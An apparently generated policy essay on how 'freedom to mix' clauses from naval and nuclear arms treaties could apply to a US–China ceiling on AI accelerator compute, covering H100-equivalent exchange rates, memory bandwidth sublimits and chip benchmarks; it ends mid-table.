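# Freedom-to-mix clauses for AI chip fleets under a shared compute ceiling

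## What freedom to mix means and how it would apply to AI chips

Freedom to mix is an arms-control term for a state's right to choose the makeup of its forces, as long as the total stays under an agreed limit. The 1979 SALT II treaty, which set a combined limit on each side's missile launchers and bombers, contained such a right. Under a similar agreement on artificial intelligence, the United States and China could each accept one limit on the total computing power of their AI chips. China could then reach its limit with many weaker chips, and the United States with fewer stronger ones.

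The case for such a clause is that the obvious ways of writing an equal limit favor one side. If each side may own a million AI chips but one side's chips are five times as fast, that side ends up with five times the computing power, and the agreement locks in its lead. If the agreement instead forbids any chip above a certain speed, a state whose chips are all slower gives up nothing, while the other has to retire much of what it owns. Design rules can favor either side, since a requirement that every chip carry some security feature is easiest to meet for the state whose makers already build it in. In each case, the disadvantaged state has a good reason not to sign.

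### One ceiling, many possible fleets

Freedom to mix means that each party can choose its own combination of chip types within an aggregate ceiling, which is a single limit on the total of everything counted, whatever its type. In an invented example, Northland and Southland agree to a ceiling of 100 units each. The exchange rate counts a weak chip as 1 unit and a strong chip as 4. Northland can make only weak chips and reaches its ceiling with 100 of them. Southland reaches its ceiling with 25 strong chips, but could also have chosen 10 strong chips and 60 weak ones.

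Northland and Southland both obey the ceiling, but they have different amounts of memory. Each weak chip carries 2 memory modules and each strong chip carries 4, so Northland has 200 modules and Southland has 100. If memory is valuable in its own right, Northland has an advantage that the ceiling doesn't limit. The usual remedy is a sublimit, which is a lower limit, within the aggregate ceiling, on one type of chip or one property.

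If the sublimit is 150 modules, Southland is unaffected, but Northland has to cut back to 75 chips and can't use a quarter of its ceiling unless it can get strong chips. A sublimit therefore removes some of the freedom the ceiling allowed, possibly for only one side. Whether that loss is justified depends on how much memory matters, which for AI chips is a great deal.

### What an accelerator does

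An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a very long list of numbers called parameters. Running the model means multiplying and adding those numbers billions of times. An accelerator is a chip built for that arithmetic, with thousands of small units that multiply and add in parallel, whereas an ordinary processor has a few dozen more versatile ones. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, became the usual standard for comparing accelerators.

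Training sets the model's parameters. Developers run huge amounts of text through the model, measure how badly it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjust every parameter slightly. The chips can work on thousands of tokens at once, so they use each parameter they fetch from memory in many calculations. As a result, training is usually limited by the speed of the arithmetic units and by the network that joins the chips.

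During inference, by contrast, a model generates its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to read the parameters again for every token. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory. If a model has 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, the chip can read through them about 48 times a second, which limits it to about 48 tokens a second for a single user. Each token takes roughly 140 billion operations, and the chip's arithmetic units are fast enough for about 14,000 tokens a second, so they would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

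Operators avoid much of that waste by serving many users together, so that the chip reads the parameters once to produce a token for each of them. But the chip must also read a separate running record for each conversation, which gets large in long conversations. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory per second, therefore often still limits generation.

The distinction between training and running AI models has also blurred. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, the model generates many attempts at a task and developers reward the good ones. Generating those attempts requires running the model, so a fleet with high memory bandwidth is useful for training models as well as for running finished ones.

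High-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes such reading speeds possible. Manufacturers stack several memory chips, run vertical connections through the stack, and place it right beside the processor, where thousands of short wires can carry data at once. HBM is hard to make, and three companies have dominated production: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In December 2024 the US government restricted sales of HBM to China, including HBM made abroad with American technology. China's own memory makers, led by CXMT, started well behind those three companies. A Chinese chip designer can therefore be short of HBM even when processors are available. If an American negotiator proposed a sublimit on memory, it would restrict something China already finds hard to get.

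### From operations per second to H100-equivalents

A ceiling needs a unit. The likeliest candidate comes from American export controls, where the Commerce Department uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{peak operations per second (in trillions)} \times \text{bit length}$$

The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works on. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to handle, and multiplying by the length stops a maker from making a chip look better by quoting its speed on shorter numbers. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of about 15,800. If the product differs between formats, the rule uses the highest. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The rule excludes the higher speeds that makers advertise for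 "sparse" data, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its TPP divided by 15,800. A hypothetical weak chip that performs 500 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 8,000 and counts as 0.51 of an H100. A hypothetical strong chip that performs 2,500 trillion has a TPP of 40,000 and counts as 2.53 H100s. Under an example ceiling of one million H100-equivalents for each side, one state could own 1,975,000 of the weak chips or 395,000 of the strong ones.

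TPP measures only peak arithmetic performance, not memory, networking or power consumption. Nvidia's H200, for example, has the same TPP as the H100 and so counts as exactly one H100-equivalent, even though it has over 40 percent more memory bandwidth.

### How Chinese and American accelerators differ

The best-known Chinese accelerators are Huawei's Ascend chips. Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Chinese factories use older processes, which generally produce slower chips that use more electricity per operation. Huawei partly compensates by putting two pieces of silicon in one package and by linking hundreds of chips with fast optical connections to work on one task. A given amount of computing power therefore tends to take more chips, cabling and electricity. Chinese companies also use some American chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said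 in November that the H200 was still the most advanced one they could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that they were ordering few while they built up their own industry, which he thought was "many years behind". Bessent was defending American policy, and although weak orders fit his account, they would also fit a Chinese decision to do without American chips.

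American companies design their accelerators for the most advanced factories, chiefly those of TSMC in Taiwan, and can buy the newest HBM. Nvidia's best chips each have high arithmetic throughput and memory bandwidth, and Nvidia sells them in racks of tightly connected processors. But Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres, and these chips are often less powerful than Nvidia's best and rely more on the network between them. A rule written around one standard chip would therefore fit the United States badly too, so American negotiators might want freedom to mix for themselves and not just grant it to China.

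The country using a chip doesn't always own it either. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites forecasts by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent. New American rules in November aimed to curtail both. Parties to a ceiling would have to specify whose total a rented chip counts toward.

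### Where Washington and Beijing stand

During Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their officials should hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first round in September. At the Washington summit later that month, the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents.

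*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They match closely, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Each promises an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither quoted passage sets any limits. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. A chip ceiling would need far more precise definitions than these announcements provide.

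Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the main result on AI was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives the broader and vaguer Chinese wording from the state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

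Officials had scheduled a further round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. In the days before that round, the two governments had announced no limit on computing power, and Bessent's stated hopes for the talks did not point towards one. He expected the sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

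The American government's public statements support his view. In September Trump described calls for his administration to slow AI development as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports Bessent's view that AI companies are responsible for their own systems and can slow their own work whenever they like. The one contrary report is Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, which relays a Fox News report that Trump said both leaders want regulations. This account is second-hand and doesn't specify which regulations he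 meant, so it is weak evidence against the rest.

Chinese officials speak more warmly of shared governance, but that falls short of accepting a cap. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in September for a global slowdown and continued limits on chip sales to China, the Foreign Ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called his essay a plan for containment. Both objected to China being held back. An equal ceiling that China could fill with chips of its own choosing might be harder to describe as containment than an export ban, though this is a guess about how Beijing would react. No Chinese official in these exchanges accepted or rejected such a ceiling.

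*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a US–China agreement in which the two countries lead a coalition to stop the development of AI far smarter than humans. Its main limits are on what people do with chips. The coalition would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations in total and would have to approve and monitor those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. It would also forbid concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at half their 8-bit speed would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one.

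The mix of chips matters a good deal to a limit on what each state may own, but hardly at all to a limit on training, because an operation counts the same on a Huawei chip as on an Nvidia one. The two limits also serve different purposes. An aggregate ceiling of one million H100-equivalents per state would keep two rivals level with each other, but it would not by itself stop either from training a very powerful model. If a fleet of that size could all work on a single task at half speed, it would pass $10^{24}$ operations in about 17 minutes.

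Scher and colleagues use a kind of exchange rate, since 16 H100-equivalents could be 16 H100s or 32 chips half as powerful. A preliminary search found no published proposal that extends this idea to a national total and gives each state the right to choose its own mix, though one may well exist. Nuclear arms control provides fuller models for such a clause.

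## Choosing a form of clause from the arms treaties

Arms treaties have let states choose the mix of their forces in four main ways. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 let the United States trade one kind of cruiser for another at a stated rate. The 1972 Interim Agreement let the United States and the Soviet Union replace old land-based missile launchers with new ones on submarines, but not the reverse. SALT II let each side choose freely within nested limits. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 and New START of 2010 set broad totals and let each government choose the mix within them.

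### A swap at a fixed price

The London treaty grew out of a quarrel over cruisers, which were fast warships smaller than battleships. The US Navy had few bases abroad and wanted long-range cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Britain had to patrol trade routes all over the world and wanted a larger number of smaller ships with 6-inch guns. A naval conference at Geneva broke down over the issue in 1927. By the summer of 1929 the two governments had agreed that their fleets should be equal, but they had not agreed on how to compare a heavy cruiser with a light one.

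The American answer was a formula, which the press called the "yardstick", for converting every cruiser into a common unit. Secretary of State Henry Stimson set out its principles in a July 1929 telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* (Office of the Historian). The standard would be a new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns, and other ships would count for less according to their displacement, age and guns. H100-equivalents work in much the same way. Stimson left out speed and armour, which he thought followed from the other factors. TPP similarly leaves out memory.

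The navy's own experts disagreed about the formula. According to Price (1989), in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*, Admiral Hilary Jones proposed

$$E = D \times A \times G$$

where E is a ship's fighting value, D its displacement, A a factor for age and G a factor for its guns. The General Board, a committee of senior officers that advised the navy secretary, thought the whole idea unsound, because the worth of a ship depends on the task it has to do. If there had to be a formula, the Board wanted only displacement and age in it. Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones, and Naval Arms Limitation*, reports that Jones valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun, since the smaller one fires faster. He also thought a cruiser kept 60 percent of its value after twenty years, where the Board thought 50. The Americans didn't tell the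 British which values they were using.

The choice of formula made little difference, despite the argument over it. At a White House meeting on 11 September 1929, President Herbert Hoover asked how many American cruisers would equal the 50 that Britain proposed to keep. The navy's answer started with 21 heavy cruisers and the ten light cruisers it already had. It also needed five new light cruisers if the formula counted only displacement and age, or four and a half if it counted guns as well. Hoover took the result as the navy's definition of parity, but the officers later insisted that they had only confirmed the arithmetic.

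The main dispute was over the 21 heavy cruisers. Britain would accept no more than 18, because a higher number would lead Japan to claim a proportionate increase. The yardstick could convert either number, so it gave the negotiators no basis for choosing between them.

They settled on 18 heavy cruisers for the United States. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, available on NavWeaps, gave each navy separate tonnages for heavy and light cruisers and limited the number of heavy ones. Article 18 (official print held by the National Library of New Zealand) let the United States give up as many as three of its heavy cruisers and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each. If it built all 18, it could start the first of those three no earlier than 1933, the second no earlier than 1934 and the third no earlier than 1935.

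| Tons allowed | United States, no swaps | United States, three swaps | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 150,000 | 146,800 |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 188,998 | 192,200 |
| Total | 323,500 | 338,998 | 339,000 |

With all three swaps, the American total comes within two tons of the British one. The figure of 15,166 therefore seems to come from dividing up the gap between the two totals rather than from judging what the ships were worth. Jones's gun factor would have given only about 10,400 light tons for a new heavy cruiser. Hoover (1930), in *Statement About the London Naval Conference*, also explained the option in terms of total tonnage, with 339,000 tons if the United States built the same types as Britain and about 323,000 if it built more large cruisers. In effect, the treaty offered the Americans 15,500 extra tons for giving up three heavy ships.

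In February 1930 Stimson had proposed a broader option that would let each country duplicate the other's cruiser fleet exactly, as Time's *Conference Brutal Parallels* reported. The final treaty gave the heavy-for-light option to the United States alone. Article 17 also let the American, British and Japanese navies move tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, ton for ton, up to 10 percent of the receiving category. American destroyers could gain at most 15,000 tons this way.

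A chip clause of this kind would start from a standard fleet and put a price on departures from it. Using the weak chip (0.51 of an H100) and the strong chip (2.53) from the earlier example, it might read:

> Each Party may own 300,000 strong accelerators and 475,000 weak ones. For each strong accelerator it gives up, to a maximum of 100,000, it may own five more weak ones.

The standard fleet comes to one million H100-equivalents, and the total is the same after all permitted swaps, which leave 200,000 strong chips and 975,000 weak ones. But a state that can't obtain 200,000 strong chips still can't fill its allowance. To reach the ceiling with weak chips alone, China would need the right to swap all 300,000 strong chips, which would give it 1,975,000 weak ones. The limit on swaps could therefore matter more to Beijing than the exchange rate. Negotiators could also bargain over the rate.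 If they added the same premium as in 1930, when a ton of heavy cruiser could be exchanged for 1.52 tons of light cruiser, each strong chip would be worth 7.6 weak ones instead of five.

### A swap in one direction

Under the freeze in the 1972 Interim Agreement, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could start building more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. According to the text and commentary in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, the United States had 1,054 of these launchers and the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618, including those it was still building. The baseline for launchers on submarines was 656 for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union, but each side could exceed its baseline by dismantling one older launcher for every new one. The United States could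 reach 710 by giving up 54 old land-based launchers, and the Soviet Union could reach 950 by giving up 210 old launchers on land or on older submarines.

Neither side could build new launchers on land, so a side that moved some of its force to sea couldn't move it back. Strategists of the time considered this the safer direction. Submarines are hard to find, so their missiles are likely to survive a surprise attack, and the side that owns them has less reason to fire first in a crisis. The two governments also agreed that dismantling of the old launchers would begin when the replacement submarine started sea trials, which limited how long a side could have both the old launchers and their replacements.

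Before any swaps, the freeze left the Soviet Union with 2,358 launchers and the United States with 1,710. Those counts were a poor guide to which side was stronger. *NSSM-28 Report* (Smith, 1969), which American officials wrote to prepare for the negotiations, compared the two forces as they would stand in mid-1969. The United States had more warheads, 4,206 to 1,505, but the Soviet warheads had more total explosive power, 7,372 megatons to 5,826. The study called such measures a better basis for comparison than the size of each force. Yet the United States proposed limiting launchers, because they were simpler to verify.

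Chip negotiators would face the same choice between what matters and what they can check. A one-way clause for chips might be:

> Neither Party may add accelerators whose memory bandwidth exceeds an agreed figure. A Party may retire such accelerators and replace them with accelerators below that figure that total the same number of H100-equivalents.

A state could then exchange 100,000 strong chips above the figure for 500,000 weak ones below it, but it could never reverse the exchange. The safe direction is much less clear for chips than for missiles. Chips with slower memory are worse at generating text, but a large number of them could still be very useful for training. If the main fear is one huge training run, this swap might do nothing to reduce that risk.

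The freeze would be a further obstacle, because whichever state had more high-bandwidth chips at signature would keep its lead, and at present that would very probably be the United States. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted unequal numbers in 1972 partly because the agreement was due to last only five years while they negotiated a fuller one. A one-way swap could likewise work for chips as a temporary measure, but it would be a poor basis for a lasting ceiling that China is supposed to regard as equal.

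### Free choice inside nested limits

In November 1974, near Vladivostok, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to replace the unequal freeze with equal totals. Under their joint statement, the *Vladivostok Agreement* (1974), each side would be allowed the same number of strategic delivery vehicles (long-range missiles and bombers). Within that total, each could have the same number of missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads, which let one missile strike several targets. The statement gave no figures, but Ford announced the next month that the limits were 2,400 delivery vehicles and 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads. American critics objected that equal numbers hid a Soviet advantage in missile size.

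SALT II, which Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed in 1979, turned those two totals into four. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* has the full text.

| Limit for each side | What counted towards it |
|---|---|
| 2,400, then 2,250 from 1981 | Launchers for land-based and submarine missiles, heavy bombers, and ballistic missiles carried by aircraft |
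| 1,320 | Multiple-warhead missiles, and bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles |
| 1,200 | Multiple-warhead missiles only |
| 820 | Multiple-warhead missiles based on land |

Article III provides that "each Party has the right to determine the composition of these aggregates". Article V repeats the right for the three inner limits. A side with the full 820 multiple-warhead missiles on land could add 380 on submarines, 120 bombers with cruise missiles, and 930 single-warhead missiles or ordinary bombers, for a total of 2,250. A side that wanted no multiple-warhead missiles on land could have 1,200 on submarines instead. A party could leave an inner limit unfilled and use the room for something the treaty restricted less, but it couldn't use spare room in the outer total to exceed an inner limit.

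In practice the parties had less choice than these numbers alone would have allowed. The composition clauses applied "subject to the provisions of this Treaty", and other provisions barred new fixed launchers on land and restricted new missile types and conversions. SALT II also never entered into force because the US Senate didn't ratify it, although both governments said for some years that they would respect its limits. The treaty is a carefully worked-out model, but there is little experience of applying it as binding law.

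Written for chips, with two inner limits instead of three, the clause might read:

> Each Party's accelerators shall not exceed 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. No more than 590,000 of these may come from accelerators above an agreed memory bandwidth, and no more than 360,000 of those may be in clusters above an agreed size. Each Party may determine the composition of each total.

The inner figures copy SALT II's proportions and have no other basis. If most American chips were above the bandwidth figure, the United States would reach the sublimit of 590,000 and have to fill the rest of its ceiling with slower chips that its companies might not want. The same sublimit would not constrain China if most of its chips were below that figure. In the Northland example, a memory sublimit hurt the side with many weak chips because it counted all the memory in a fleet. This one counts only the chips above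 a threshold, so it could hurt the side with strong chips instead.

START I, signed in 1991, kept this approach. It set an overall limit of 6,000 warheads, with sublimits of 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles, 1,540 on heavy land-based missiles and 1,100 on mobile land-based missiles.

### Free choice under broad totals

Some governments wanted a single total long before the nuclear treaties. In the 1920s France proposed giving each navy one total tonnage to divide among ships of any class as it liked. Braisted writes that Jones fought the idea because it threatened the existing system of separate limits for each class.

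The Moscow Treaty was closer to the French idea. Its first article, printed in Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (2002), required the United States and Russia each to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic nuclear warheads by the end of 2012. Each country would "determine for itself the composition and structure of its strategic offensive arms". The article set no sublimits and did not define a countable warhead, referring instead to statements the two presidents had made in 2001. The older START treaty, with its detailed rules, remained in force alongside it.

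New START, which superseded the Moscow Treaty in 2011 (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2019), used almost the same words about composition but set three totals. Each side could have up to 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not (NTI, *New START Treaty*). None of these totals limited a particular type, so a side could have put all its warheads on land-based missiles, which SALT II would have prevented.

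Even this looser treaty needed more than one limit. The negotiators added the limit of 800 as the talks went on, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. It restricted how many spare launchers a side could keep, and so how quickly it could expand its deployed force. The warhead total also included an exchange rate, since each bomber counted as one warhead, as *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) (2010)* notes, although a bomber can carry many more. A side could therefore fit more weapons under the warhead limit by using bombers. A chip formula that undervalued one kind of accelerator would similarly let a party fit more compute under the ceiling by using that kind.

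*New START* gives the treaty's expiry date as 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier, during the war in Ukraine. The suspension came from Russia's wider conflict with the United States and had little to do with the composition clause, which suggests that a well-drafted right to mix does little to keep countries participating in a treaty.

For chips, this form would need only two sentences:

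> Each Party's installed accelerators shall not exceed 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, and its installed and stored accelerators together shall not exceed 1,143,000. Each Party shall determine for itself the composition and structure of its fleet.

The second figure keeps New START's ratio of 800 to 700. China could fill the installed total entirely with weak chips, and the United States entirely with strong ones, without needing each other's approval. The clause would also let either country choose the chips with the most memory bandwidth per H100-equivalent.

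### What the parties gain and what they have to count

| Form | Choice it leaves | What the parties must count | Dispute it settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priced swap (1930) | A few trades between named types | Ships and tonnage by type | How Britain and the United States could be equal with different cruisers |
| One-way swap (1972) | Old launchers for new ones at sea | Launchers by type and age, and dismantling | How to stop the build-up while letting submarine forces grow |
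| Nested limits (1979) | Any mix that respects the inner limits | Launchers and bombers, and which missiles have multiple warheads | How to have equal totals and still restrain the most feared missiles |
| Broad totals (2002, 2010) | Almost any mix | Warheads; under New START also delivery systems and spares | How to cut forces without dictating their structure |

Giving parties more freedom does not always reduce the counting a treaty requires. The Moscow Treaty left parties the most choice and required little information. New START left them nearly as much choice but required them to count warheads on deployed missiles, which is harder than counting launchers. A chip ceiling in H100-equivalents would be similarly demanding, because inspectors would need to know the performance of each chip model as well as the number of chips.

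Nested limits look like the best starting point for a US–China clause. The two countries' fleets differ, each would want an equal total, and each would have particular worries about how the other used its freedom to mix. The Vladivostok negotiators faced much the same combination. A priced swap could deal with the difference between fleets, but the parties would first have to define the standard fleet, and accelerators change too quickly for one definition to last. A broad total would be easier to agree on because the parties wouldn't have to negotiate sublimits. It would be the better choice if fleets with equal H100-equivalents had roughly equal capabilities, but the importance of memory makes that doubtful.

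### Where chips differ from warships and missiles

Governments own cruisers and missiles and can decide which to build as a matter of defence policy, but companies own most accelerators and use them to earn money. If the United States had a right to choose its mix, officials would have to divide that right among Google, Amazon, Microsoft and many smaller firms, each with different needs. Governments would also argue about which civilian equipment to leave out. Naval negotiators faced this problem when American officers complained that Britain had five times as many large merchant ships fit for conversion into cruisers, none of which counted towards its naval tonnage. Graphics cards for video games could prompt the same complaint, since people can also use them for AI.

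Chips are also far more divisible than warships. A light cruiser of the period might displace 7,000 tons, so 15,166 tons was enough for two ships with a little left over. One strong accelerator uses about 0.00025 percent of the example ceiling, so a state can adjust its mix almost continuously. This makes swaps easier to calculate, but small errors in the exchange rate add up across a large fleet. If the rate undervalued the weak chip by 10 percent, a fleet made up entirely of weak chips could exceed the intended ceiling by about 110,000 H100-equivalents. Chips are also easier to hide, and nobody can count them from a satellite the way the superpowers counted missile silos.

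Chips are also replaced faster than warships. Under the London treaty, most new cruisers were not due for replacement for 20 years, while companies commonly write off AI servers over five or six. New START gave the parties seven years to reach its limits, according to the U.S. Department of State, and a whole chip fleet could be replaced in that time. The formula would also need to treat age differently. The yardstick reduced a ship's value as it wore out, but an old accelerator that still works can do as many operations a second as when it was new, and falls behind only because newer chips are better.

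Networking is the most awkward difference between chips and the weapons these treaties covered. Ten light cruisers can't combine to make a battleship, but thousands of weak accelerators can work on one model if the connections between them are fast enough. This strengthens the case for freedom to mix, because weak chips can replace strong ones more fully than light cruisers could replace heavy ones. But a fleet's capability also depends on how its owner has connected it, so a state could change what its chips can do by joining several clusters into one, without changing the chips themselves. The naval and nuclear treaties didn't have to deal with this, because moving missile launchers closer together doesn't make the missiles more powerful.

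## Setting the exchange rate between weaker and stronger chips

The simplest exchange rate is a plain compute rate, which values each chip in H100-equivalents. To apply it, negotiators would need each chip's specifications and an agreed number format. The speeds below are in trillions of operations a second, without sparsity.

| Accelerator | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (watts) |
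|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 80 | 3.35 | 700 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | none | 96 | 4.0 | 400 |
| Nvidia B300, rack version | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 288 | 8.0 | 1,400 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 22.0 | no firm figure |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780 | 1,500 | none | 128 | 3.2 | no firm figure |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 128 | 1.6 | no firm figure |
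| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 | 4.0 | no firm figure |

The Nvidia speeds are the company's own ratings, and those for Rubin, its newest generation, are preliminary. The Ascend 950's 8-bit and 4-bit speeds come from Xu's (2025) speech at Huawei's annual conference, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. The table's 16-bit figure assumes the chip runs half as fast at 16 bits as at 8 bits. Xu also said a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs delivers up to 300,000 trillion operations a second, or about 780 trillion per chip. The 910C's memory figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. The two Ascend 950 chips contain the same processor silicon and differ only in memory.

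At 16 bits, the Ascend 950 and the B300 match the invented weak and strong chips of the earlier examples.

### Which number format sets the price

The parties could rate every chip by its 16-bit performance, or follow the American export rule and use whichever format gives the highest TPP.

| Accelerator | Price at 16 bits | Price at highest TPP | Chips that fill the example ceiling at 16 bits | At highest TPP |
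|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 6,670,000 | 6,670,000 |
| B300 | 2.53 | 3.80 | 395,000 | 263,000 |
| Rubin | 4.05 | 8.86 | 247,000 | 113,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1,266,000 | 1,266,000 |
| Ascend 950PR or 950DT | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1,975,000 | 1,975,000 |

The choice of format makes no difference for most chips because, like the H100, they have about the same TPP in every format. But Nvidia gave the B300 extra capacity for 4-bit arithmetic, so it runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. The highest-TPP rule therefore raises the amount a B300 counts against the ceiling by half, and it more than doubles the amount for Rubin. The amount doesn't change for Chinese chips, so the rule cuts an all-B300 American fleet by a third without shrinking a Chinese one.

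Each side could call the other's preferred rule unfair. If the exchange rate were based on 16-bit performance, an American fleet of B300s would have one and a half times the 4-bit computing power of a Chinese fleet of Ascend 950s. Under the highest-TPP rule, the two fleets would have equal 4-bit power, but the American fleet would have two-thirds of the Chinese fleet's 16-bit power. Which gap matters more depends on what developers use 8-bit and 4-bit numbers for. They commonly run finished models at either length. Training at 8 bits is also established, while 4-bit training is newer and may not suit every model.

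A loosely written definition would leave the exchange rate ambiguous. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second "or" a TPP of 15,824. The two definitions agree for an H100, but a B300 counts as 2.53 H100s under the first and 3.79 under the second. They measure training runs differently, counting the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so that a developer can't make a run look smaller by using numbers with fewer bits. If the parties also rated chips by raw operations, a B300 would count as 7.6 H100s and an Ascend 950 as about one.

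Published counts in H100-equivalents don't settle the exchange rate either. The research group Epoch AI compares chips at 8 bits, except for the 910C, which it compares at 16 because that chip has no 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. This way, a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so a negotiator who compared Epoch AI's fleet total with a ceiling based on the highest TPP would undercount the American side.

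The highest-TPP rule looks better, mainly because of Rubin. Rubin is about four times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits, but nearly nine times as fast at 8 bits. A 16-bit rate would therefore count less than half of Rubin's 8-bit advantage, even though developers already use 8-bit formats for both training and inference. It would also encourage makers to put their improvements into whichever formats the treaty ignored. American companies would have some reason to complain that 4-bit speed they don't always use counts against the ceiling, but they could reduce that count by buying chips with less of it.

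However, the rule is biased against the 910C because multiplying by bit length counts one 16-bit operation as two 8-bit ones. A developer who can train in 8-bit floating point gets 1,979 trillion operations a second from an H100 but only 780 trillion from a 910C, which has to use 16 bits. For that job, the 910C is worth 0.39 of an H100, about half the value the rule assigns it. The gap is smaller for running models, where the 910C can use 8-bit integers, and it disappears with the Ascend 950, which handles 8-bit floating point directly.

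Even after choosing a format, the parties would have to list exact versions of each chip. Epoch AI lists the B300 at 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which matches the version Nvidia sells for ordinary servers, rather than 15,000. That version would count as 3.42 H100-equivalents, so the total for 300,000 B300s could differ by about 114,000 H100-equivalents depending on the version. Nvidia also advertises 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for Rubin in inference, using circuits that compress data as it passes through. If the parties didn't treat that compression as a form of sparsity, each Rubin would count as 12.7 H100-equivalents instead of 8.9.

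### A discount for lower utilisation

No chip reaches its peak speed on real work. The share of the peak it achieves, called utilisation, depends on the software, the network and the job as well as the chip. Huawei's software is younger than Nvidia's, so a Chinese negotiator might argue that a 910C does less work than one would expect from its TPP and should count for less than 0.79.

The most detailed published measurements don't support that for inference. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, ran DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, on 256 Ascend 910Cs in one of Huawei's 384-chip systems. Six groups of 16 chips handled prefill, the stage of inference in which the model reads the user's prompt, and the other 160 handled decode, in which it writes the answer. The team then compared the speed of each stage with published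 results for Nvidia's H100 and for the H800, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links between chips.

| System | Prefill, tokens a second per chip | Per trillion operations of peak speed | Decode, tokens a second per chip | Per trillion operations of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 5,655 | 3.76 | 1,943 | 1.29 |
| H100 | 6,288 | 3.18 | 2,172 | 1.10 |
| H800, DeepSeek's normal service | 4,026 | 2.03 | 1,850 | 0.93 |
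| H800, DeepSeek's test profile | 7,839 | 3.96 | 2,325 | 1.17 |

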